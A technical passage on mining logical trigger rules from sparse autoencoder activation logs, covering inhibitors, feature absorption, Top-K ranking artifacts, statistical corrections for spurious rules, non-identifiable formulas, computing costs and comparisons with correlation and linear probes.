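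The main test of the rules could hardly have detected such exceptions. For each target, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest value scores and paired each with the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. Ranking these 10,000 pairs by a gradient on a small sample of text gave higher recall with fewer pairs, but lower precision, than ranking them by the weights alone. The positive examples were the target's strongest activations, and the negatives were random text where the target was off. Random text seldom contains "://" followed by "com", and even more rarely with "twitter" in between, so leaving out "unless twitter" barely lowers a rule's score. The researchers acknowledge that their test favours recall because it contains few near misses.

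To look for inhibitors, they took the top pair for each target and searched for a distractor, a feature with a higher attention score than the pair's earlier feature and a negative value score. The reported share of features with a distractor is over a quarter in the abstract and over a third in the introduction, both apparently for the first layer, and a majority in the results section. The appendix shows the share rising with depth, which reconciles the majority with the lower first-layer figures. It gives no exact percentages, so the safest reading is more than a quarter of features in the first layer and more than half overall. These figures count a pattern in the weights and cover only one pair per target. The search would also miss a feature with a higher attention score and a small positive value score, which can divert attention just as well.

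The effect also shows up in text. Depending on the layer, between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained the pair also contained the distractor, and the target's average activation was lower in those examples. This is the same contrast as in the constructed log, except that it is based on how strongly the target fires rather than whether it fires.

For the first layer, the researchers also found the word that most strongly activates the distractor and added one to four copies of it to the start of texts containing the pair. The average activation fell with each added copy but didn't come close to zero. Many distractors may therefore weaken a feature without switching it off, and a log with a threshold of zero would not record the change. The researchers used the original text as the baseline, but any added word takes some attention, so a comparison with added neutral words would have made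 the test stronger.

People who write feature descriptions usually read the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Those examples are the least likely to contain an inhibitor, and someone reading a list of web addresses is unlikely to notice that Twitter is missing. A log is more likely to reveal an inhibitor if it includes rows with both the pair and the distractor. A researcher can also use the weights to identify a possible distractor, even one that is rare in the text, and then test that one exception with the log or newly written text instead of searching thousands of items.

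Counting rules are harder to represent in a log. Another first-layer feature tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times, but a column that records only whether "games" is present can't capture that. The miner would need more items, such as "games appears at least twice".

### Exceptions made by the dictionary

Some exceptions in a log come from the autoencoder rather than the model. In absorption, a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover. For example, one latent may stand for "starts with s" and another for "starts with st". On "stasis", the "st" latent supplies most of the information that the token starts with s. Training favours few active latents, so the general one can stay off. The log then shows a feature that fires on words starting with s unless they start with "st", even though the model may still represent the first letter as usual.

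Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in their 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using a criterion from Chanin and colleagues, who studied absorption on the same first-letter task. A token counts as absorbed if a linear probe correctly identifies its first letter from the model's activations, none of the letter's general latents fire, and another active latent supplies at least 40% of the signal the probe uses. In Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, of which 20 or 40 were active per token, 22% to 32% of correctly classified tokens were absorbed. The rate was at most 2.4% in Top-K autoencoders with 160 or more active latents, and at most 7.8% in the ReLU autoencoders.

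In one Top-K autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" did not fire on 682 test tokens that start with s. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent absorbed 306 of the 486. That latent fires on "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with s. An exception search could easily find this latent.

Absorption is usually spread across many more latents. In a Top-K autoencoder with 65,000 latents and 40 active, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents. Most stood for words or stems, often with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". It took 26 latents to account for half of a letter's absorbed tokens, so a formula would need 26 negated items to explain that half.

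Many misses have no inhibitor. Only 19% of the tokens that a letter's best-matching latent missed were absorbed. For example, the latent for "b" misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber", and only 1 of 84 such misses was absorbed. The model represents the first letter of these words weakly, so the latent had less to detect.

A log with known labels is enough to estimate how much absorption an autoencoder has. Across the Top-K autoencoders, the share of tokens on which a specific latent fired without any general one correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. But real inhibition inside the model could produce the same pattern. To check a single exception, one can test whether a probe can still detect the general property in the model's activations, or repeat the analysis with a less sparse autoencoder. In the Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 latents, when a specific latent fired, the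 general one also fired 41% of the time with 40 latents active, 91% with 160 and 99% with 640. An exception that disappears when more latents are active probably came from the sparser autoencoder rather than the model. But too many active latents make the general ones less specific. With 640 active, a typical letter's general latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters.

Top-K autoencoders can also create exceptions through ranking alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latents, where only the two with the highest scores can be active. For an input x, the latents' scores are 1, x + 2 and −x + 2.

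| x | Scores | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1, 0, 4 | first and third |
| 0 | 1, 2, 2 | second and third |
| 2 | 1, 4, 0 | first and second |

A miner would conclude that the first latent fires unless the second and third both do, although its own score never changes.

Ranking explains most of the missing general latents in the Top-K autoencoders for Gemma. With 20 active latents, the general latent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where a specific latent fired without it, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. A ReLU autoencoder with the same scores would have recorded it as active. But it usually ranked well below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 when 80 or more latents were active. Removing one stronger latent would move a general latent only from 500th to 499th, still far outside the top 80, so it makes little sense to call any single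 latent the inhibitor.

Logging each latent's score before the ranking step reveals these cases. In the example with three latents, the first one's score would be positive in every row, leaving no exception to explain. ReLU and JumpReLU latents depend only on their own scores, so an exception that also appears with one of those autoencoders can't be caused by ranking, though it could still be absorption.

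## Spurious rules and formulas the log cannot tell apart

A spurious rule holds in the log but doesn't describe what makes the feature fire. It differs from the exceptions that absorption and ranking create, which are real properties of the latents. Spurious rules have several causes, and a check that exposes rules with one cause may miss those with another.

| Cause | Example | What can expose it |
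|---|---|---|
| Chance | A rare word happens to appear in three passages where T fires | A corrected significance test or held-out documents |
| Common cause | "Quarter" predicts T because financial news contains a lot of both | Comparing passages of the same type |
| Redundancy | "Bank", "interest" and "please" predict T no better than "bank" and "interest" | Testing the extra word only where the shorter rule holds |
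| Near-duplicate features | Two latents fire on almost the same tokens | Mining again on resampled documents |
| Unrepresentative corpus | No passage contains both "mortgage" and "river" | New text |

### Rules that hold by chance

Minimum thresholds for support and confidence do little to keep out spurious rules. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, report that on one standard dataset, the top 197 million rules by these measures were all negative dependencies, in which the condition made the consequence less likely.

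They recommend Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that Kingfisher uses, as a safe default. Suppose T fires in n of N rows, an itemset X holds in x rows, and both happen in a rows. The test keeps N, n and x fixed and computes how often a random placement of T's firings would give an overlap of a or more:

p = Σ C(n, k) · C(N − n, x − k) / C(N, x), summed over k from a to the smaller of n and x

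If an unrelated word appears in five rows of the constructed log and T fires in three of them, the rule "if the word appears, T fires" has 60% confidence, a lift of 6 and a p-value of 0.8%. Among 16,384 unrelated words with five rows each, about 137 would score at least this well, so scores that look convincing for one word are expected by chance when testing that many.

Testing pairs makes the problem much worse. With 16,384 candidate features there are 134,209,536 pairs for one target, and testing each at the 5% level gives about 6.7 million false alarms if none of them matters. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value below about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real rules. A researcher who can tolerate some false rules can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected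 share of false rules among those reported. Khera does this across large dictionaries in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, using tests that switch features off.

Tarone's correction, from 1990, recovers some of the lost rules by ignoring tests that could never reach significance. Suppose a log has 168,964 tokens, and each latent and the target fire independently on 0.1% of them. A pair has its lowest possible p-value when the target fires on every token where the pair occurs. That value is about 10⁻³ if the pair occurs on one token, 10⁻⁶ for two and 10⁻⁹ for three. Only about 95,000 pairs occur on three or more tokens. Dividing 5% by 95,000 gives a threshold of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, which no pair with one or two tokens can reach, so it is safe to leave those pairs out of the count. The new threshold is about 1,400 times looser than Bonferroni's, so a pair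 that occurs on three tokens now passes if the target fires on all three.

According to *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features* (2017), Terada and colleagues were the first to combine this correction with itemset mining, in a 2013 method called LAMP. *Redesigning pattern mining algorithms for supercomputers* (2015) explains that itemsets that hold in the same rows have the same p-value, so LAMP counts them as one test and divides the significance threshold by the number of closed itemsets that are frequent enough to test.

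Closed itemsets still overlap, which makes even this correction stricter than necessary. A permutation test estimates the right threshold from the log itself:

1. Shuffle the T column and leave the other columns alone.
2. Compute the p-value of every itemset and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the 50th-lowest of the recorded values as the threshold.

Only about 5% of shuffles produce any itemset below that threshold. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) found that reliable results take 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles, and introduced an algorithm that avoids mining the log again for each one.

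### Keeping documents whole

These tests treat rows as independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each. T fires on every token of ten legal documents, and an unrelated item holds on every token of ten documents with British spelling. There is about a 10% chance that the two groups share a document. If they share one, T and the item occur together on 100 tokens, compared with ten expected by chance. Fisher's test on tokens then gives a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰, even though the whole overlap comes from one document that happens to be in both groups.

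Shuffling individual tokens has the same problem, because it breaks up the long runs that produced the overlap. The shuffle should instead move each document's T values as one block, with all documents first cut to equal length. About 10% of such shuffles give at least as much overlap, so the rule fails the test.

Holding out data is a simpler protection. Hämäläinen and Webb describe searching for rules in one part of the data and testing only selected ones in the other. With 100 selected rules, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005 instead of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This split must also keep documents whole. If tokens from one document are on both sides, a rule that reflects one author's habits will seem to hold on new data. Copies of the same news story should also stay on the same side.

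### Rules that pass these tests anyway

A common cause produces a real association, which will pass permutation tests and recur in held-out documents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are financial news. "Quarter" appears in half of them and T fires in half, independently. In the other 900 passages, "quarter" appears in nine and T fires in a different nine. "Quarter" then predicts T with 42% confidence and a lift of 7.2. But within the financial passages, "quarter" doesn't help predict T, which fires in 25 of the 50 passages with the word and 25 of the 50 without it.

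*Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) includes this comparison in mining by using the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares rows within each category and pools the results. The test can only adjust for recorded categories.

The missing cause may even be a feature that the autoencoder never learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 latents each. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common. If a rare feature triggers the target but has no column in the log, a miner will use other latents that tend to fire when it is present.

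A redundant rule gets its significance from a shorter rule that it extends. Suppose "please" appears in 40 of the 80 constructed rows with "bank" and "interest", and T fires in 33 of those 40 and in 27 of the other 40. Adding "please" raises the rule's confidence from 75% to 82.5%. The longer rule has a p-value below 10⁻²⁷ on the whole log, but almost entirely because of "bank" and "interest". The right test compares the 40 rows that contain "please" with the 40 that don't. Its p-value is about 10%, so there is little reason to keep the word.

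Near-duplicate latents are harder to separate. If two latents fire on almost every "mortgage" token, both predict T, and noise in a few rows determines which one the miner selects. Resampling the documents and repeating the search can reveal this. If the formula keeps switching between the two latents, the log supports including one of them but doesn't show which. Training a second autoencoder can show whether a latent reappears, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that recurrence doesn't confirm what the latent means.

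### Testing rules or compressing the log

Instead of testing each rule, one can choose a whole rule set by description length, as ExplaiNN does. This also accounts for the number of candidates, because naming one of 134,209,536 pairs takes about 27 bits, so a pair must shorten the description of the data by more than that to be worth including.

Compression also offers some protection against rules that fit by chance. The 100 firings in the constructed log could fall in about 2⁴⁶⁴ different sets of rows. There aren't enough short descriptions for them all, so any code can save s bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ˢ of these sets. If T's firings were random, the probability of saving s bits or more, after counting the bits needed to state the rules, would therefore be at most 2⁻ˢ. Requiring a saving of at least 4.4 bits keeps this probability below 5%, but a miner that accepts any saving,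 however small, has no such protection.

If the researcher looks at T before fixing the encoding, this bound does not hold. Galbrun notes that a designer can make some types of pattern shorter to write down than others, which invites accusations of bias. The bound applies to the rule set as a whole and gives no error rate for individual rules.

Corrected testing limits the probability of reporting any itemset unrelated to T, but it may return hundreds of redundant itemsets that don't necessarily combine into a good formula. Compression usually returns a short list. When two latents are near-duplicates, testing tends to report both, while compression keeps one and doesn't show that the other would have worked as well. Neither method can detect a common cause that the log doesn't record.

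### Descriptions that fail on new text

The rule for the letter "b", which scored well on a balanced sample and poorly on the full vocabulary, was too broad for its latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for this problem without using descriptions. They showed a language model passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the latent.

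The test used latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of their ten generated passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. A latent that fires on 80% of similar text would fire on half or fewer of ten passages about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82, but it can hardly explain the 23. The quality of the generated text does not explain the failures either. Human judges, who did not know which passages were real, rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from activating examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. The test excluded rare latents and those that need a long context, so failures may be more common in the full dictionary.

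Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found latents that fire on text that doesn't fit their descriptions and fail to fire on text that does. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into the ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, which were easier to find by chance because they kept the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations reported in the main results, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect.

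A language model then tried to write counterexamples for 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each latent, it wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The language model could revise its attempts up to ten times, so this shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text.

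A miner working from the same two corpora could easily report that a latent fires on reasoning, and held-out text from those corpora would support the rule, because words such as "wait" accompany the reasoning there too. Text where only one of them appears is much more informative. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) likewise found that descriptions tend to be too broad, and that non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones are better at exposing this.

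### Random models and random autoencoders

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this error in a language model with random weights. Without a correction, some directions in the model's activations correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes that result. In harder cases, though, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

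Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings the latents from both had similar interpretability scores, especially in the larger models. However, the latents from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while most of those from random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

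Rules mined from a random model can be correct, since a latent may fire on one particular word. But they reflect the text and the network's architecture, not anything learned in training. A useful control is to train an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model, log its activations on the same documents and mine that log with the same settings. If the trained model's rules are no more complex or precise than the control's, they are weak evidence that the model learned those conditions.

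Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. In the version that came closest to normal training, the mean interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 after normal training. Each latent's stored direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point, which still left room to learn. The version more relevant to activation logs randomly set the weights that determine when each latent fires, froze them, and trained only the threshold and the stored directions. About 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7. A latent's column in the log can therefore be readable even when training has barely influenced what activates the latent.

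### Formulas that fit the log equally well

Even with no noise and no false associations, two different formulas can fit every row. The constructed log came from the first of these:

(A ∧ B ∧ ¬D) ∨ C

((A ∧ B) ∨ C) ∧ ¬D

In the second formula, "river" also stops "mortgage" from making the feature fire. No passage in the log contains both words, so any statistic that compares the formulas' predictions with T gives them the same score. One formula may have a shorter description, but only because of the notation. In DNF the second formula needs five items instead of four, since "not river" has to appear in both ANDs. If brackets are allowed, as above, both formulas need four.

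The same problem affects every combination missing from the log. Nine of the sixteen combinations of the four words never occur, so 2⁹ = 512 different on/off functions fit the data perfectly. Twenty items have 1,048,576 combinations, so a log of 168,964 tokens must lack at least 879,612 of them. More text of the same kind won't help if it never contains the missing combinations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term non-identifiability for cases where several explanations fit the data equally well, and distinguishes it from errors caused by too little data. It discusses restricting the allowed explanations, for example to short formulas, as one remedy. This can leave a single answer, but it is right only if the feature's real condition is short in the chosen notation. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for ANDs of latents, which can separate a concept perfectly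 from all other observed inputs and still cover large regions of activation space with no observations.

New inputs can decide between the two formulas, but only if the formulas make different predictions about them.

| Words in the new passage | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| "mortgage" and "river", with or without the other two words | on | off |
| "mortgage" with "bank", "interest" or both, but no "river" | on | on |
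| "river" with just one of "bank" and "interest", but no "mortgage" | off | off |

A sentence such as "They took out a mortgage on a cottage by the river" is therefore a useful test, while one about a bank's mortgages is not. Several such sentences with different wording are safer, in case "cottage" affects T. In this small example, nine passages, one for each missing combination, would determine the condition. With more items, a researcher can keep a few short formulas that fit the log and write inputs for which those formulas give different predictions.

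Some combinations of conditions can't occur in any text, such as one token being two different words. Formulas that differ only on those combinations give the same result on every possible input, so only a change inside the model could separate them.

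## Computing cost at the size of real feature dictionaries

Apriori needed only 17 counts for the constructed log. A log from a real dictionary has thousands of columns and often millions of rows, but the amount of computation needed to mine it depends mostly on how many features are active in each row.

Adding tokens is the mildest problem, because twice as many take about twice as long to mine. A log of ten million tokens with 50 active features each fits in about 2 GB if it stores only the active features. Adding features to the dictionary increases the number of possible combinations much faster, but a miner that goes through the log token by token processes only the combinations that occur there. A token with 50 active features has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about 10¹⁵ subsets of all sizes, regardless of dictionary size. By comparison, a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million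 possible pairs and 733 billion possible triples, and a dictionary of a million has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible triples.

Items from earlier tokens and layers make each row longer, and the number of combinations rises much faster than the number of items.

| Items in the row | Active items | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer, one token | 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| one layer, ten tokens | 500 | 124,750 | 20.7 million |
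| ten layers, ten tokens | 5,000 | 12.5 million | 20.8 billion |

### The worst case is a dense table

In general, no polynomial-time method can even count the patterns a miner would return, unless P = NP. Counting the frequent itemsets in a table is #P-hard, a result that *Reductions for Frequency-Based Data Mining Problems* (2017) credits to Gunopulos and colleagues. A polynomial-time method for this problem could also be used to count the solutions of any logical formula in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP. Counting formal concepts is also #P-hard, according to *On formal concepts of random formal contexts* (Sakurai, 2021), which cites a 2001 proof by Kuznetsov.

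Listing every concept is hard because there can be so many. *Computing Iceberg Concept Lattices with TITANIC* (Stumme, Taouil and colleagues, 2002) reports that Ganter's Next-Closure algorithm finds each concept in time that grows with the number of rows times the square of the number of columns. But a table can have as many concepts as 2 to the power of its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For 16,384 latents and at least as many rows, that is about 10⁴⁹³². A square table reaches this limit if each row contains every item except one, and the missing item is different in each row.

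Searching only for rules about one target doesn't avoid the problem. *Computational Complexity of Three Central Problems in Itemset Mining* (Bessiere, Belaid and Lazaar, 2020) proves that deciding whether any rule with a given item in its consequence reaches a given confidence is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a table where a rule with 50% confidence exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Every row lacks at most four items, and the rule needs one item for each variable in the formula. Sparse logs don't have such nearly full rows. Capping rule length removes the difficulty, since trying every rule of up to three items takes polynomial time.

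Sparse logs stay far below the worst case because each row contains only a small share of the possible itemsets. A row with 50 active latents contains 20,875 itemsets of one to three items. Ten million such rows contain 209 billion occurrences, so at most 2.1 billion distinct itemsets can appear in 100 rows or more. The real number should be much lower. If the latents fired independently and equally often, an average pair would appear in 93 rows and an average triple in 0.28. Real latents are neither independent nor equally common, but most triples will still be too rare to reach 100 rows.

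Adding negated copies of the features eliminates this advantage, because every row then contains 733 billion triples, as many as the original dictionary could form. Nearly all of them are too common for a support threshold to remove.

Sakurai also proved that when each entry of a table has an even chance of being 1, the average number of concepts eventually grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. A log with negated copies also has 1s in half of its entries, but those entries are far from random, and the proof guarantees the bound only for tables with more than about 10¹⁰ rows and columns in total. The fruit classifiers described earlier are more direct evidence, since their lattices grew roughly twentyfold with "off" items.

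### Cheaper searches and what they miss

The most effective way to reduce computation is to mine only the rows where one target fires, plus matched controls, which are similar rows where it doesn't. A control might be the same word in another document. If the target fires on 0.3% of tokens, this removes most of the log but keeps the near misses that are most likely to contain an inhibitor. The researcher must still compute each rule's confidence on the full log. Matching also hides the effect of whatever the researcher matched on. For example, if every control has the same current word as a firing, mining can't reveal that the word matters.

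Capping rule length at two or three items reduces the number of combinations the most. Karabulut and colleagues ran exhaustive miners with a minimum support of 5% on tables with only 35 and 57 columns. Once conditions had three or four items, the miners produced millions of rules and run times reached hours. But a capped search misses longer conjunctions. Prophecy's rule for the digit 5 had 12 conditions, and a capped search could return only fragments of it, which would look like several imprecise rules.

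Another option is to keep only features that come before the target in the computation and whose weights or gradients suggest an effect on it. A shortlist of 500 latents has 20.7 million triples instead of 733 billion. This filter also removes many features that only share a cause with the target. However, gradients are only a local estimate. If the target is off, a gradient taken after the ReLU is zero for every input, including the inhibitor that switched the target off. The gradient therefore has to be taken before the ReLU. It is simpler to rank features by how well each one alone predicts the target, as ExplaiNN did in runs of up to six hours, but this can miss combinations, as noted earlier.

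Sampling rows works well for common itemsets and badly for rare ones. Riondato and Upfal (2011), in *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling*, showed that the sample size needed does not depend on the size of the log or the dictionary. To estimate the frequency of every itemset to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any estimate is further off, it is enough to draw

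(2 / ε²) · (d + ln(1/δ)) rows

where d is at most the number of items in the longest row. (The 2 rests on a constant that other researchers measured experimentally.) With 50 active latents, an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1.06 million rows. But an error of one percentage point is useless for a target that fires on 0.3% of tokens. Reducing it to 0.01 points takes 10,000 times as many rows, more than the log contains. If the error only has to be small relative to an itemset's frequency, the sample still grows slightly faster than one over the lowest frequency of interest. It therefore makes sense to keep every row where the target fires and sample only the others.

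Stumme and colleagues introduced iceberg lattices, which keep only the concepts whose support meets a minimum. In their example, a table of 8,416 mushrooms with 80 on/off attributes, the full lattice has 32,086 concepts, but only 32 have a support of at least 55%, and 7 have at least 85%. Those 32 concepts are enough to derive the support of all 116 itemsets that are frequent at the 55% level. Their algorithm computed the full lattice in 98 seconds on a computer from around 2000, compared with 528 seconds for Next-Closure.

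A minimum support makes the lattice smaller and easier to read, but it cuts concepts from the bottom, where the rare triggers and exceptions are. At a minimum support of 5%, the constructed log keeps seven of its ten concepts. The lost concepts include {C, T}, the "mortgage" trigger, and {A, B, D}, the passages where "river" stops the feature. The same threshold would remove almost every concept from an autoencoder log. An iceberg lattice built only from the rows where the target fires would keep the common triggers, but the exceptions are in other rows and need a separate search.

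### Neural rule miners

Aerial+, Karabulut and colleagues' method, trains a small autoencoder instead of counting itemsets. The autoencoder learns to restore rows of the table after random noise has altered them. It has fewer internal units than the table has items, which forces it to learn which items go together. To test a condition, Aerial+ sets the condition's items to 1, gives every other column equal probabilities for each of its values, and runs the autoencoder. If the output probability is at least 0.5 for each of the condition's items and more than 0.8 for some other item, Aerial+ records a rule from the condition to that item.

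On five standard tables, it returned fewer rules than exhaustive miners, and these rules still applied to every row.

| Table | Items | FP-growth and HMine: rules | FP-growth: seconds | HMine: seconds | Aerial+: rules | Aerial+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 117 | 1,180 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 321 | 0.38 |
| Chess | 71 | 30,087 | 12.4 | 0.70 | 16,522 | 0.22 |
| Spambase | 155 | 125,223 | 21.4 | 2.14 | 43,996 | 1.92 |

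The speed advantage depends on the dataset and the competing miner. HMine, another exhaustive miner, was almost as fast on Spambase, and both exhaustive miners were faster on Mushroom and the two smallest tables.

Karabulut and colleagues estimate that Aerial+ could handle tens of thousands of features in a day on a laptop, which looks optimistic. By their own analysis, the time to extract rules with up to two items grows with the cube of the number of items. If the time for the whole Spambase run grew at that rate, 16,384 items would take about 26 days. The true figure could be much lower, because training time grows more slowly and Aerial+ drops unpromising items along the way. A variant that looks for only one target's rules reads fewer outputs, but without further pruning it still has to run the autoencoder on 134 million pairs of items.

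Aerial+ had a clearer advantage on wider tables. *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2025) used gene-activity tables with about 18,000 columns and 6 to 86 rows. With conditions of two items, FP-growth took about 1,000 seconds on 150 columns, and Aerial+ was 10 to 100 times faster. But every gene has a value in every row, so each column adds an active item to every row, whereas most columns added to a sparse log are inactive in any given row.

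Nobody seems to have tested Aerial+ on items as rare as latents. The rules it found in the five standard tables had an average support of 32% to 62%. It also does poorly with few rows, a concern when a target seldom fires. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of rows by replacing the autoencoder with a model already trained on many other tables. This gives good rules from about 100 rows, but the model must predict each column separately, so it suits a shortlist of latents better than a full dictionary.

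### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

A search for units that act together can scale to millions of prompts if it keeps only a few units for each one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (November 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They scored every neuron at each prompt's last token by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They then kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers, or 150 of 430,080 neurons per prompt.

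The researchers then linked neurons that appeared in the same top-five lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used a standard network-clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities at six levels of detail, and kept the communities with up to 128 neurons. This search counts only pairs of neurons. A prompt with 150 neurons has 11,175 pairs, compared with 551,300 triples.

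On another ten million prompts, the researchers tested whether removing a community substantially changed the prediction, whether keeping it preserved the prediction when they removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers, and whether those layers mattered to the prediction. For 10.3% of prompts, some community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve.

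Each prompt has many chances to pass, with different communities and sets of layers, so these figures need a baseline. In a smaller run on one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of test prompts, and communities with shuffled neurons covered 2.9%. Choosing neurons by activation alone gave 2.5% to 2.7%, which suggests that gradients are much better than activation strength for narrowing a list of candidates.

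Of the communities that a language model classified, 42% were for common phrases such as "each other". Only 3% were for grammar, but those covered 15% of the explained prompts. One community has six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of these neurons barely changes the prediction, but removing several can change it a lot. They therefore act more like a k-of-n rule than an AND, although they contribute unequally.

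Nearly 90% of prompts remained unexplained. Some of the computations may involve too many neurons, but Shilov and colleagues point out that the search could also have missed communities because the data had too few relevant prompts, the scores picked the wrong neurons, or the clustering split up a group. The search covered only the last token, and at each level of detail a neuron could belong to only one community. A community is also just a list of neurons, without the AND, OR or NOT needed for a trigger condition. Because the scores ignore sign, the list can mix neurons that promote a prediction with neurons that oppose it.

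### An estimate for one target and for all targets

Suppose a log covers ten million tokens and records 16,384 latents from one layer, with 50 active on each token. The target latent belongs to a later layer with a dictionary of the same size and fires at the average rate, on about 30,500 tokens. Adding 69,500 matched control tokens gives 100,000 rows. Suppose also that one processor core counts ten million itemsets per second and that the miner counts every itemset up to the length cap, without pruning.

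| Search | Itemsets counted | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| one target, same token, up to three items | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 3.5 minutes |
| one target, ten tokens, up to two items | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 21 minutes |
| one target, ten tokens, up to three items | 2.1 × 10¹² | 2.4 days |
| all 16,384 targets, same token, up to three items | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 40 days |
| all 16,384 targets, ten tokens, up to three items | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 108 years |

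Mining one target therefore takes little compute. Mining all targets would take about 15 hours on 64 cores at a single token, but 1.7 years on the same machine with ten tokens. These figures exclude running the model and checking the surviving rules on the full log. Pruning rare itemsets would shorten the longer searches considerably. It would also be necessary to limit memory use, since 100,000 rows can contain up to two billion different itemsets even at a single token.

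A same-token search that counts all the targets in one pass over the full log would take about 12 days instead of 40, because it needs no controls. But it would have to store counts for up to 10¹³ pairs of itemset and target, so processing the targets one at a time is more practical.

If a dictionary had a million latents but still only 50 active at a time, each row would take no more computation to mine. But the average target would fire on only 500 of the ten million tokens, so collecting 30,500 firings would require a log about 60 times as long. Testing the rules may take more work than mining them. If each of 16,384 targets produced 20 rules, there would be 327,680 to test. Switching features off in groups would reduce the number of interventions, but a great deal of work would remain.

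## Correlation, probes and formula search compared with mining

Interpretability researchers rarely mine rules. They more often compute correlations, train probes, or search for a formula over human-labelled concepts. All of these methods can be applied to the constructed log to investigate when T fires.

### Correlation

For two on/off columns X and T, the correlation is

r = (p(X, T) − p(X) · p(T)) / √( p(X)(1 − p(X)) · p(T)(1 − p(T)) )

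where p(X) is the share of rows with X on and p(X, T) is the share with both on. It is 0 if the columns are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Item or combination | Correlation with T |
|---|---|
| C ("mortgage") | 0.61 |
| A ("bank") | 0.36 |
| B ("interest") | 0.36 |
| D ("river") | −0.11 |
| A ∧ B | 0.64 |
| A ∧ B ∧ ¬D | 0.76 |

Ranking the four words doesn't show that "bank" and "interest" make T more likely only when they appear together, because two words that each made T somewhat more likely on their own could have the same correlations. The pair scores higher than any single word, but we have to test combinations to find that out, as a miner does.

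"River" has the weakest correlation, although it is the only thing that stops T. A word that appeared in 100 passages with neither trigger would also have a correlation of −0.11 with T, without stopping T in any of them. Among the 80 passages with both "bank" and "interest", the correlation between "river" and T is −1.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the target is on if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are usually fitted to labelled examples by logistic regression. The weighted sum used earlier for the constructed log (1 for "bank", 1 for "interest", 3 for "mortgage" and −1 for "river", with a threshold of 1.5) is such a probe, and it reproduces T in every row. It therefore captures the AND, the OR and the inhibitor, which the correlations do not show.

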